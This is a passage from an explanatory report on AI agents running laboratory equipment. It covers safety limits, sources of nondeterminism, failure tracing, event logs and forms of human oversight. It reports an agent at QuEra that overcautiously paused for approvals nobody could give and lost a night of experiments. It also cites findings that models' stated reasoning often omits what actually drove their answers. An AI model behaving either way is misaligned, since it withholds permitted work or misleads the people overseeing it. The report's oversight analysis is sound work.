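The design is a proposal, and its inventors call a practical test the most urgent next step. They also say that their measure of determinism doesn't guarantee scientific correctness. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, takes a related approach for biology laboratories. A fixed state machine takes the model through designing, verifying and correcting a plan, so that the plan meets the hardware's requirements before execution.

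### Limits in the driver

A plan can pass all of these checks and still send an instrument a bad value, so the device-level limits in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard are a useful last check. An agent can read the limits in the driver's reference file and plan around them, but they apply even if it doesn't. The same limit should cover an agent that acts live and a script that runs overnight, though it wouldn't cover a program that bypasses the driver and uses the manufacturer's interface.

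A limit in a device's driver protects the device better than the experiment. The driver for a hotplate built to reach 300 °C would accept a request for 200 °C. That is fine for an empty plate but dangerous under a flask of diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C and catches fire easily. To refuse the request, the software would need a record of what is on the hotplate.

### Safe-SDL: correcting a request

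Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SDL*, call this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap": a command can be correctly written and physically dangerous. Their framework starts by defining the states in which the laboratory may operate:

```
C = {x : c_i(x) <= 0 for every i}
```

Here x contains the state of the whole laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, positions and materials, and each c_i is one constraint. For a flask that must stay at or below 80 °C, the constraint is c = T − 80, where T is its temperature. Other constraints can specify which chemicals must not come into contact, or where a robot arm must not go.

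Refusing requests above 80 °C isn't enough, because a flask that heats up quickly can overshoot. The framework therefore uses a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin and limits how fast it may shrink. For the flask, a simple version is:

```
h = 80 - T
dh/dt >= -γh,  so the heating rate must be at most γ(80 - T)
```

With γ at 0.1 per minute, the flask may heat at up to 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, at 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If the model requests 5 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller doesn't refuse. It chooses the permitted rate closest to the request, which is 2 °C per minute. In general, it finds the permitted control u that minimises

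```
||u - u_AI||²
```

where u_AI is the control the model requested.

This smooth correction is useful for equipment that can't stop halfway. But the guarantee depends on equations that describe how the flask heats up, and on the controller being able to change the temperature enough. If a reaction releases heat faster than the cooling removes it, no permitted setting will keep the flask below 80 °C.

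The correction can also change the experiment, although *Safe-SDL* presents it as preserving the scientific intent. A chemist who studies the effect of heating rate and gets 2 °C per minute instead of 5 has run a different experiment. The event log should contain both the requested and the actual rate, and the model needs the actual one to interpret the result correctly.

For separate operations, such as moving a plate, *Safe-SDL* borrows the database transaction, a group of changes that happens either completely or not at all. The software creates the request, reads the current state and locks the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the outcome against the constraints, carries it out and confirms the new state. After a failure, it aborts, logs the event and rolls back. Rollback is only partly possible in a laboratory. Software can release a locked robot arm, but it can't take a reagent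 back out of a mixture, so the checks before execution matter more than in a database.

The paper supports the need for such limits with results from LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety on which current models made significant errors. Those results are a good reason not to trust a model's own judgement of what is safe, but they don't measure how many accidents the proposed controls would prevent.

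### VERID: checking a copy of the workbench

Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, a post from October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and use the results for the next design. Google connects agents to a liquid-handling robot through a framework called VERID. According to Zhang Mengran's report on the post for *Science and Technology Daily*, the software maintains a digital twin of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm, the volume and type of liquid in each well and the remaining pipette tips. Before it sends a command, it checks that the needle won't hit anything, that the pipette won't draw air from an empty well and that the containers match. It also keeps video and a record of the robot's actions.

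Unlike PRISM's digital twin, VERID's stays up to date during the work, so the software can reject a command that an earlier step has made invalid, such as drawing from a well that is now empty. A fixed range on the pipette's volume can't catch this kind of error.

The twin is useful only if it matches the real workbench. If liquid evaporates from a well and no sensor measures the loss, the twin will show more liquid than the well holds and may approve a command that draws air. Google calls VERID a research prototype, and its researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

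### What each kind of limit catches

These designs mostly complement each other, because each has different information about the experiment.

| Problem | Software that can refuse it | What the software must know | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed request | Schema for one call or a whole workflow | The required fields, types and connections between steps | A well-formed request with the wrong value |
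| Unsafe setting | Driver limit or control barrier function | The safe range, and for a barrier function how the equipment responds | A setting that is safe for the device but not for its contents |
| Instrument conflict | Device service or digital twin | Who is using the instrument and where everything is | A change made by hand that no sensor detects |
| Overspent budget | Gate that compares requests with campaign limits | The approved amount and the amount used so far | An unapproved change to the stored limit |
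| Hazardous chemistry | Compatibility rules or a separate hazard check | What each container holds and how the substances react | A reaction missing from the rules, or a wrongly labelled bottle |
| Invalid experiment | Partial checks, such as required controls | What the experiment is meant to find out, and what would count as evidence | A well-run experiment that answers the wrong question |

Invalid experiments are the hardest to prevent. Code can enforce a budget by comparing two numbers before each action. Hazardous chemistry is harder to prevent, but a laboratory can at least list many dangerous combinations in advance. An experiment's validity depends on how well it answers a question, and the request to the instrument usually doesn't include that question.

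The Toronto campaign could easily have gone wrong in this way. In the wells with hypochlorite, nearly all of the starting material disappeared, but little of it became the dye. If the approved metric had been how much starting material the reaction consumed, the agent would have ranked these wells far too high. The gate would not have caught the error, because every injection would still have used an approved well and method, and the ranking would have used the approved metric.

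Some problems only become apparent after the run. In one of Google's experiments, a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system seemed to have found a better molecule. When it added controls, it found that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The digital twin could not have caught this problem, because the robot had moved the right liquids to the right places. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

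Strict rules can also reject good experiments. For example, a gate that discards every dose-response curve with a poor fit would discard curves that fit poorly because the drug really does behave unusually at high doses. A temperature limit rarely has this drawback, because overheating the equipment seldom produces useful results.

Laboratories can still enforce parts of good experimental practice in software. In the Toronto replay, the agent's instructions were to treat an injection as invalid if the signal from a reference substance was below 340,000, retry once, and then exclude the well. Ordinary code could apply the same rule without relying on the model to follow it. *AEGIS* (Setty et al., 2026) proposes validation and monitoring for liquid-handling robots that take the assay into account. A gate can also reject any plate without control wells, as long as someone who understands the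 experiment has decided which controls it needs.

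## How predictable is a run at each degree of control?

People who call a laboratory system predictable may mean that the same input always leads to the same action, that every action comes from a set known in advance, or that the experiment reliably succeeds.

A fixed script can do well on the first two and fail on the third. The five-point sweep on Claude-Light sends the same five green levels in the same order every time, and it can't send anything else. But on a bright afternoon it will still fit a straight line to saturated readings. QuEra's two relocking scripts were both fixed code, yet one succeeded far more often than the other. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, similarly distinguishes a working instrument from a scientifically valid result, and argues that the two need different tests.

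Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate consistency from success in a formula. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successful runs p, and average this score over all tasks:

```
consistency = (2p - 1)²
```

An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, but so does one that fails every time. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. (Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for something else again, namely whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.)

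### Why the same request can get different replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this draw is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a small difference grows in an agent. One different token can change a tool call and therefore its result, which becomes part of the input for every later step.

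Kitchin asked a model five times for the Reynolds number of a flow, a simple calculation from four given quantities. The correct answer is 109,375. Three replies were right, one was ten times too high and one a hundred times too high.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes replies more alike, because the software then always takes the most probable token. Kitchin warns that the replies can then be "reproducibly wrong", and they can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that one prompt, sent 1,000 times to an open model at temperature 0, produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

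The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 = 0
0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) = 0.1
```

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The reply to a laboratory's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token is most probable when two are almost equal. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75 and 43.91 percent in one run, and 46.64 and 46.65 percent in another.

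One study tested four open models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the models always choosing the most probable token. In the worst case, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding changes the probabilities themselves, so it can also affect replies at higher temperatures.

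Whether fixed settings can remove the variation depends mainly on who runs the server. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a later version, which can also repeat the random draws at higher temperatures. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem". A laboratory that runs an open model on its own machines can use these methods. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when a commercial model runs on someone else's servers, fixing the random draws usually doesn't control the batches or the hardware.

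A perfectly repeatable model is guaranteed to give the same reply only if its input is the same, and an action selector rarely gets the same input after its first measurement. Two of Kitchin's readings at the same green level differed by 16. In the conventional loop, such a difference changes the next green level by only 0.0003. With a language model, there is no guarantee that a small change in a reading will lead to a small change in the next action. The model's input can also change if someone edits the instructions, adds a tool or updates a document that the system retrieves.

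The last source of variation is the model. Kitchin notes that vendors may retire a model after just a few years, which can make older work impossible to reproduce. A script the model wrote will still run, but a laboratory that uses the model as a subroutine or an action selector needs a replacement model and has to repeat its tests.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a run has 40 steps, and each succeeds 99 percent of the time regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that all of them succeed is

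```
0.99^40 = 0.67
```

or about 67 percent. If checks catch and correct four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, and the result is

```
0.998^40 = 0.92
```

So the checks reduce the share of failed runs from one in three to about one in thirteen.

Software testing provides some evidence that longer runs are less stable. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests infotainment systems by working through their menus. The developers ran six test scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three steps had the same outcome every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error, and the completed runs of each scenario gave consistent results. In a laboratory, a stopped run is easier to notice than one that finishes with a wrong result.

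The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true of physical experiments. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists instrument drift, ageing reagents and clogged dispensers among the common causes of failure, and any of these can spoil many steps at once. At an error rate of 1 percent per step, 100 runs of 40 steps contain 40 errors. Independent errors would affect about 33 of the runs, but if a clogged dispenser caused all 40 errors in a single run, the other 99 would succeed.

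Multiplying the success rates can therefore overstate the number of failed runs. But the figure of four errors caught in five may be far too optimistic, because a check that relies on a drifting sensor can miss every error the drift causes. One error can also lead to the next, as with the bubbles at Genentech.

### What 59,049 sequences mean for testing

A branch selector that makes ten decisions with three options each has

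```
3^10 = 59,049
```

possible sequences. If a run takes ten minutes, trying each sequence once would occupy the instrument for about 410 days. An action selector that sets the green level to two decimal places has 101 options at each decision, and ten decisions allow about 10^20 sequences. Nobody can test them all.

Many sequences lead to the same state. The branch selector on Claude-Light has over a million possible sequences, but its small steps can only end at one of 21 green levels, and a person can measure all of those in under a minute. Measuring the levels is enough because the LED's brightness doesn't depend on its earlier settings. In chemistry, the order of steps often matters. For example, pouring water into acid, rather than acid into water, can make the mixture boil and spatter.

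An execution gate also reduces the testing needed. To show that the green level never exceeds 0.6, a programmer can test the line of code that enforces the limit instead of every sequence of requests the model might make. Permitted sequences can still produce bad experiments, so the laboratory has to try a sample of them. If 300 typical runs in a row succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent. That figure applies only to the tested version of the model, under similar conditions.

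### The same spectrum, analysed sixteen times

Letting the model choose a tool but not the method inside it can make a system more repeatable. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach at FORTH, a research centre in Crete. In the FORTHought platform, a language model selects a tool and fills in its settings. The tool is ordinary code that runs one researcher's usual analysis and rejects any call that doesn't match its schema.

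The test used photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after a light source excites it. The researcher wants to know how the peak intensity I grows with the power P of that source, and in particular the exponent b:

```
I = a × P^b
```

To build the tool, the team put thirty questions to the doctoral student who normally does this analysis. Seven of her answers contradicted the first version. For example, it assumed the wrong peak shape and fitted one curve where she uses two. That version was also fixed code, so it would have made the same mistakes every time.

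The team then gave the same data file and the same plain-language prompt to FORTHought and three commercial systems, and ran each four times.

| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Exponent b | 1.025 each time | 0.899 to 1.000 | 1.001 to 1.025 | About 0.24, from invalid fits |
| Largest difference in peak intensity | Under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | Not applicable |
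| Average time per run | 34 seconds | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 found one peak in the first run and two in the others, and it changed its method of subtracting the background. Claude always found one peak, but in most runs it was the wrong one. Its values for b were close to the tool's, so someone who checked only b would have missed the problem. Gemini left out the same unit conversion in all four runs. Its errors weren't independent, so a majority vote among the four runs would have confirmed the mistake.

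The comparison favours FORTHought because it contained the researcher's method, while the commercial systems had to choose their own from a short prompt. Part of the difference may therefore come from its builders' knowledge rather than its fixed code. A fairer test would give a model the student's thirty answers, have it write one script, and run that script four times. The four results would probably match about as closely as FORTHought's.

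Some variation is also harmless. Adamidis and colleagues analysed the data with another reasonable method and got 1.036, which is within the fit's uncertainty of ±0.027. Claude's range for b is narrower than that uncertainty, but GPT-5.5's lowest value is far outside it. The team used one dataset and doesn't claim that models that write their own analysis code can never be reproducible. It recommends fixed tools for settled procedures and sees less benefit from them in exploratory work, where the researcher hasn't yet chosen a method.

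### Plans vary more than their execution

A larger study, *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues, 2026), measured planning and execution separately. An agent was given laboratory data on colour centres, tiny light-emitting defects in diamond and silicon carbide, and had to work out which physical model explained the measurements. It planned the analysis, wrote the functions it needed and then ran them.

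The team first had the agent write 30 plans for each experiment from the same description, then compared the plans in pairs by F1 score (1 is a perfect match). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lists of candidate physical models scored 0.64 for the diamond experiment and 0.84 for the silicon carbide one. The lists of analysis methods scored 0.58 and 0.66, respectively. A more recent model, Claude Fable 5, had similar scores, between 0.61 and 0.86.

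Next, the team kept one plan for each experiment and ran the analysis 35 times. With Sonnet, the middle half of the values for each physical quantity spanned less than 1.8 percent of the median for diamond, and less than 0.06 percent for silicon carbide. This measure excludes outliers, and some of Sonnet's silicon carbide analyses produced values far from the rest. Kleidermacher and colleagues suggest that the results agreed so well partly because the runs kept using the same functions, from a library the agent had written before the analysis.

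A fixed plan doesn't always make runs predictable. *CodeScientist* (2025), which describes an earlier system that runs experiments in software, reported high variance even with identical plans. How much the plan leaves open probably matters, as do improvements in models since then.

Variation in plans can be useful. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Gains from routine engineering appeared in every run, but on one task the improvement depended on an unusual idea that the agent found in only two of four runs. A team whose experiments run on a computer can run the agent four times and keep the best result, but in a laboratory each attempt may use up samples.

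None of these studies repeated a physical experiment. The closest evidence on choosing experiments comes from Cissé and colleagues, whose work Adamidis and colleagues summarise. Cissé's team ran five reasoning models as optimisers, twenty times each, and found that the same model could produce results below half its own average. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), a finance study, found that two runs of the same agent on identical data reached opposite yes-or-no conclusions in 12 to 20 percent of cases, depending on which of three models the agent used.

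### The four arrangements compared

Few of these measurements match an arrangement exactly, so the table gives the basis for each entry. FORTHought is closest to the subroutine arrangement, because the model fills in a request and fixed code does the rest.

| Arrangement | Same input, same action | Actions within a known set | Experiment succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subroutine | Usually, if the format leaves little choice (measured: four of four FORTHought runs) | Yes, if code checks every reply (reasoning) | Only in conditions the surrounding code can handle (reasoning) |
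| Branch selector | Less certain when a result lies close to the line between two options (reasoning) | Yes, because code lists the steps (reasoning) | Depends on whether the list includes a suitable step (reasoning) |
| Procedure writer | Plans vary (measured: Kleidermacher and colleagues); a finished program follows the same rules each time (reasoning) | Yes, as far as someone has checked the program (reasoning) | Depends on the program (measured: 99.3% for the QuEra script that Claude wrote) |
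| Action selector | Least likely, because each new result changes the input (reasoning; measured only in software tests, by *ARIA*) | Only with a restricted tool list or a gate that the model can't bypass (reasoning) | Can vary widely between runs (measured for optimisers, by Cissé and colleagues) |

A laboratory can measure the first column for its own action selector without using any samples. It can take the recorded history from one turn of a real run, send it to the model fifty times and count how many different actions the model requests. If the requests differ in ways that would affect the experiment, that decision may be better left to a fixed rule or a person.

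## How can a failed run be traced to its cause?

Someone investigating a failed run wants to find where it first went wrong. This is easiest when few components could have caused the fault and the laboratory has recorded each one's inputs and outputs. The more the model decides during a run, the more of these records the investigator needs.

### One wrong setting, four investigations

Suppose the target for Claude-Light's green reading is again 30,000. The first measurement, with G at 0.5, gives 32,322, so G should go down, but the second measurement runs with G at about 0.51.

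If the model was a subroutine, it only turned the user's sentence into a target and a tolerance, and fixed code calculated the level. The exact value is then a useful clue. A wrong sign in the code would have produced a level of 0.537, but the event log contains 0.5109. The investigator can work backwards through the formula:

```
target = 32322 + (0.5109 - 0.5) × 62466 = 33003
```

The code's target was therefore about 33,000. The user wrote "thirty thousand", but the model's one reply contains 33,000, and the range check accepted it because it lies between 0 and 65,535. The investigator had to check only one formula and one reply.

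With a branch selector, the log records the model's choice as one of four words. If the word is "lower", the model was right and the programmer mixed up two lines of code. If it is "raise", the choice was wrong for a reading of 32,322, but the model may never have received that reading. One of Kitchin's functions returns the red, green and blue readings as a plain list, and only the documentation gives their order. A program that takes the first number instead of the second sends the model a red reading, such as 1,814, for which "raise" is a sensible reply. The investigator needs the model's full input to tell whether it chose badly or received the wrong reading.

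With a procedure writer, the investigator reads the program and looks for the line that raises the level when the reading is too high. Running the program in a simulator should reproduce the fault every time. The investigator can correct the line without knowing why the model wrote it, but needs the exact program that ran, which may not have been saved. Kitchin notes that his simple measurement loop keeps its data only in memory until the program closes, and an unsaved generated script would be lost in the same way. He also had a model write a script that creates and runs a second file, so the record has to cover everything the program started.

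Failures are hardest to trace when the model is the action selector. The model requested `measure(R=0, G=0.51, B=0)`, a valid call that the gate accepted. It may have misread the target, or it may have made a small change on purpose to see how the sensor responds, which is a reasonable experiment. Every later choice depended on the result, so the investigator has to go through the history turn by turn and judge where the choices stopped making sense, and two experts could easily disagree about where that happened.

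### What the event log has to hold

| Record | Example of a fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Replies that changed after the vendor updated the model |
| Full input of every call, including instructions and retrieved documents | A red reading in place of the green one |
| Replies and tool arguments, including rejected ones | A target of 33,000 where the user wanted 30,000 |
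| Approvals and changes to limits, with the person and time | A larger budget that nobody approved |
| Versions of the code, drivers and analysis | A different result from the same data after an update |
| Calibration | A line fitted in a bright room and used in a dark one |
| Sample identity and position | Two swapped tubes, or a problem that affects only some wells |
| Instrument response: raw readings, status and error codes | A saturated sensor, or a command the device never carried out |

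*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* gives a similar list that also includes the approved design and any revisions to the analysis. Revisions matter because someone can change a result long after the instruments have stopped. If a researcher drops a well from a dose-response curve a week later, the log should contain both versions of the curve and the reason for the change.

The log entries also have to be in the right order and linked to the right request. The Carnegie Mellon equipment ran on three computers. If their clocks differ by a few seconds, the combined log may show the plate reader starting before the arm has delivered the plate. A shared clock helps, as does an identification number that stays with each request from the model through the gate to the device. Refusals are easiest to trace if the software records which check caused each one, as the Toronto system does. The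 model should have no way to edit the log.

### What a transcript leaves out

A conversation transcript contains the model's messages, its tool calls and the results the program returned to it. It is an incomplete account of the run because, as *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out, it isn't evidence of what the instruments physically did.

Suppose the transcript contains a request for G = 0.46 and a reading close to 30,000. The driver may have returned an old reading by mistake, or the LED may have failed while sunlight reached the sensor. The driver's log would show that the command was sent. A new, time-stamped reading and a picture from Claude-Light's camera would together be much better evidence that the LED was on. Many laboratory commands have no such confirmation. A liquid handler's report that it dispensed 10 microlitres often means only that its plunger completed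 the movement.

Transcripts can also contain the model's reasons for its choices, such as "I raised G slightly to test the sensor's response." These reasons are also generated text and may not describe what led to the choice. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

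Newer models have replaced both, and laboratory decisions are not multiple-choice questions, so the rates may be quite different in a laboratory. But the result is a good reason not to close an investigation just because the model has offered a plausible explanation. Asking the model afterwards why it raised the level has the same weakness. A better test is to change the input and see whether the model's choice changes.

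### Replaying a run

Replay means feeding recorded data back into part of the system. For example, the investigator can give the model 50 separate runs of its recorded input from the second turn. If the model raises the green level in only two of the replies, the original choice was probably due to chance. If it does so in 48, something in the input makes that choice likely.

Suppose the instructions include an old note that the sensor reads too high, so the model assumes the true value is below the target. The investigator deletes the note and sends the input another fifty times. If the model now nearly always lowers the level, the note was probably the cause, whatever reason the model gave. The test can be run without moving any instruments, but it requires the same model version, which the vendor may have retired.

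Replay can also test a new decision rule on old results. This works better when the rule only interprets existing data, as a stricter limit for rejecting poor curves does, than when it chooses the next experiment. In the failed Claude-Light run, the corrected code would set G to about 0.463, but the log has no reading at that level. The investigator can estimate one from the fitted line, but that makes the replay a simulation, with no information about how the room light would have affected the reading. All the readings logged after that point come from a different sequence of settings.

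On Claude-Light, the obvious solution is to take the missing measurement, which needs a second or two and no material. A chemistry laboratory often can't do this. The Toronto team could replay its campaign with the wells in a different order because the agent had measured all of them, but the team couldn't learn from the archive what would have happened with an amount of oxidant that wasn't on the plate.

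The plate that the Carnegie Mellon agent discarded is a harder case. If the readings survive, someone can test a rule that leaves out the saturated well and keeps the rest of the curve, but not a rule that dilutes the well's contents and measures them again, because the plate is gone. To check such decisions, a laboratory has to store part of each sample as well as the data.

### Tetsuwan: an error with no error message

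Some faults can't be traced to a wrong setting. In the pipetting study mentioned earlier, about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edge of the plate. Tetsuwan Scientific ran that study to improve its compiler, the software that turns a protocol into instrument commands. The compiler includes a model of how precisely a pipette dispenses, and the company wanted to make the model's predictions more accurate. According to noze, the study covered four liquids, 300 types of transfer and 1,508 conditions.

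Wells at the edge of a plate tend to lose liquid faster than those in the middle, and 36 of the wells on a standard 96-well plate are at the edge. If the pipette puts exactly 10 microlitres into one of them and half a microlitre evaporates before the measurement, the result looks the same as if the pipette had dispensed 9.5. An investigator who searched the log for the first bad step would not find one, because the model's request was correct, the gate was right to accept it, and the liquid handler dispensed the right volume.

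The log can still contain the evidence if it includes each well's position and the times of dispensing and measurement. Sorting the errors by position would then show that the edge wells differ from the rest. But this only works if position varies independently of the variable being tested. If the robot always put the smallest transfers at the edge, nobody could tell from these data whether small transfers are imprecise or edge wells lose liquid.

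*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that Tetsuwan made several corrections of this kind. The team randomised the order of the dispenses, subtracted blank readings, filled the wells to a constant volume beforehand and masked bubbles. The company says most of the project's effort went into designing the experimental loop, not the predictive model.

The published results of this campaign are also hard to trace, because sources give different figures. Tetsuwan compared its refined model with the manufacturer's datasheet on 45 sessions held back for testing, and reports that the model did better in 33, with p ≈ 0.003. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this one-sided if neither were better.) Anthropic reports 31 of 45 with p ≈ 0.001, and noze repeats those figures.

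Anthropic's count of 31 wins doesn't match its p-value. According to the blog post, 31 wins should give a p-value of about 0.016 in a two-sided test, or 0.008 in a one-sided test, which only considers whether the new model is better. For Tetsuwan's count of 33 wins, a two-sided test gives 0.0025, which agrees with Tetsuwan's p-value, and a one-sided test gives about 0.001. Anthropic's p-value may therefore have been calculated from Tetsuwan's count, but only the results of the individual sessions can show whether this is so. Both versions put the improvement over the datasheet at roughly 12 percent, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

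### Locating the failing step automatically

Reading through a long history by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Each failure is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They then tested three automated methods. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, the leading reasoning models at the time, were not accurate enough to be useful in practice.

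These figures are from May 2025 and are best read as a starting point for the field, because both the models and the methods have changed since then. *ASCon* (2026) presents a newer method and cites at least nine other methods and tools.

The gap between the two scores is large partly because of how they are defined. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent and still pick the wrong step. In a system like AutoLabs, an investigator might know that the sub-agent for amounts made the mistake but not in which calculation, which would still save some time.

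Researchers also define the failing step differently. The *Mechanistic Study* uses the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. On Claude-Light, these can be many steps apart. Raising the green level at the second measurement is the first error, but eight measurements remain, so the run can still succeed. If the model never recovers, failure becomes inevitable only when the tenth measurement misses the target. In chemistry the two are often the same step, because a first error such as adding the wrong reagent to the only sample already makes failure inevitable.

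None of this work appears to have been tested on physical experiments, so the results may not apply to them. These methods attribute every failure to a step in the transcript, even if the real cause was evaporation or a ceiling light. In the Genentech trial, for example, a transcript would contain every retry but not the foam in the well.

A model is more likely to find the cause of a failure if it can test its explanation. In QuEra's relocking project, Claude could try each change to the script on the live laser and see whether it helped. According to noze, by morning the script restored the lock in about six seconds and succeeded 96 percent of the time in the development run. But when the hardware failed, Claude couldn't diagnose the problem. QuEra attributes this to Claude's understanding of the equipment coming from code rather than from the physical machine.

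## What can a human supervisor review, approve and stop?

A supervisor who catches a mistake in time can save a sample that diagnosing the failure later would not recover. Whether they catch it in time depends on what the system shows them and what the machines have already done by then. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that a promise to keep a human in the loop means little unless that person also has the relevant evidence, enough time to evaluate it, an understanding of the alternatives and the ability to refuse.

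### One wrong temperature under four kinds of oversight

Suppose a robot has to add an enzyme to eight tubes and keep them at 37 °C for an hour. The tubes hold the last of a tissue sample. The model sets the heating block to 95 °C, which would destroy most enzymes. The block can reach that temperature safely, so its driver would not reject the setting.

A person who reviews the procedure before the run sees every step, including any wrong temperature, and can spend a day checking it without losing anything, because the robot hasn't moved. This review suits a model that writes the full procedure in advance. If the model chooses each action during the run, there is no finished procedure to review, so the reviewer sees only the goal, the tools and perhaps a plan that the model may later abandon.

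A person who approves each action sees a request to set the block to 95 °C. By then the robot has mixed the enzyme into the sample, so the person has to decide before the mixture spoils at room temperature. The request may also look normal, because 95 °C is a common setting in other procedures, such as copying DNA. Approving each action also takes time. At 30 seconds each, the 465 tool calls in the Toronto campaign would have taken nearly four hours to approve.

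The person can instead approve limits once and handle exceptions, as the Toronto researcher did. Code rejects the request and alerts someone if the limits include a maximum of 40 °C, but lets it through without an alert if they allow the block's full temperature range.

With monitoring, the person watches the temperature rise and can press a stop button. A block that warms by 3 °C per second takes 23 seconds to go from 25 to 95 °C, and many enzymes stop working well before it reaches 95 °C. Someone who looks away for half a minute will be too late to stop it. Light can do damage even faster. On Virginie Ruetten's microscope at the Janelia research campus, a limit in the device keeps an agent from applying too much laser power and bleaching the sample, so nobody has to react in time.

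| Form of oversight | What the person sees | Time to decide | What is already irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the run | The whole procedure, or only a goal and a tool list if the model will choose live | Hours or days | Nothing |
| Approval of each action | One request and the results so far | As long as the sample can wait | The effects of all earlier actions |
| Limits approved once, with exceptions referred to a person | The limits at the start, then only the exceptions | No deadline for the limits; for an exception, as long as the paused experiment keeps | Everything the system has used or changed within the limits |
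| Monitoring with power to stop | Live readings, camera pictures and alarms | Often seconds | Everything up to the stop, and whatever continues after it |

The last entry matters because a stop button controls the machines and can't directly stop a reaction. Hot tubes stay hot for a while, and a reaction that releases heat may continue after the heater is off. The Toronto system's emergency stop also lets a running injection finish. A laboratory therefore has to define a safe stopped state for each experiment, which can include leaving the cooling on.

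Most laboratories will combine these forms and save individual approval for the actions that matter most. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends classifying commands by their physical effect. Even a "read" command may start a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen to light.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

The qPCR agent at the University of Washington asks the researcher whether to stop the run. The researcher sees the relevant evidence and has a simple choice, but the reaction continues while they decide. Each cycle can at most double the amount of target DNA, so an answer five cycles late can mean up to 32 times as much. Stopping early is probably a smaller mistake than stopping late, because the researcher may be able to run a few more cycles on the cooled samples later but can't undo extra ones.

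Neither Anthropic's summary nor the blog post mentions a time limit for the answer, or what the agent does if no answer comes. This hardly matters when a researcher is nearby, but overnight the agent's default would determine the result, and "stop and cool" would usually be a better default than "continue".

At QuEra, Claude worked on the laser overnight, and noze reports that it often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky. Nobody was there to answer, so some experiments stayed paused all night. The laser wasn't damaged, but the team lost hours it had wanted to use. The tuning trial ran 363 experiments in 16 hours, and at that pace a nine-hour pause means about 200 fewer experiments. QuEra's team still thought that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

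Whether a wait is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

```
wait for approval if  p × q × L > W

p = probability that the action is wrong
q = probability that the person notices
L = loss if the wrong action goes ahead
W = cost of waiting
```

QuEra's agent controlled roughly $0.7 million of equipment. Suppose that losing a night to wait for a person's approval costs $1,000, and that the person would certainly notice a mistake. Waiting is then worthwhile if the action has more than a 1 in 700 chance of ruining all of the equipment. If the person would notice only half of such mistakes, the chance has to be greater than 1 in 350.

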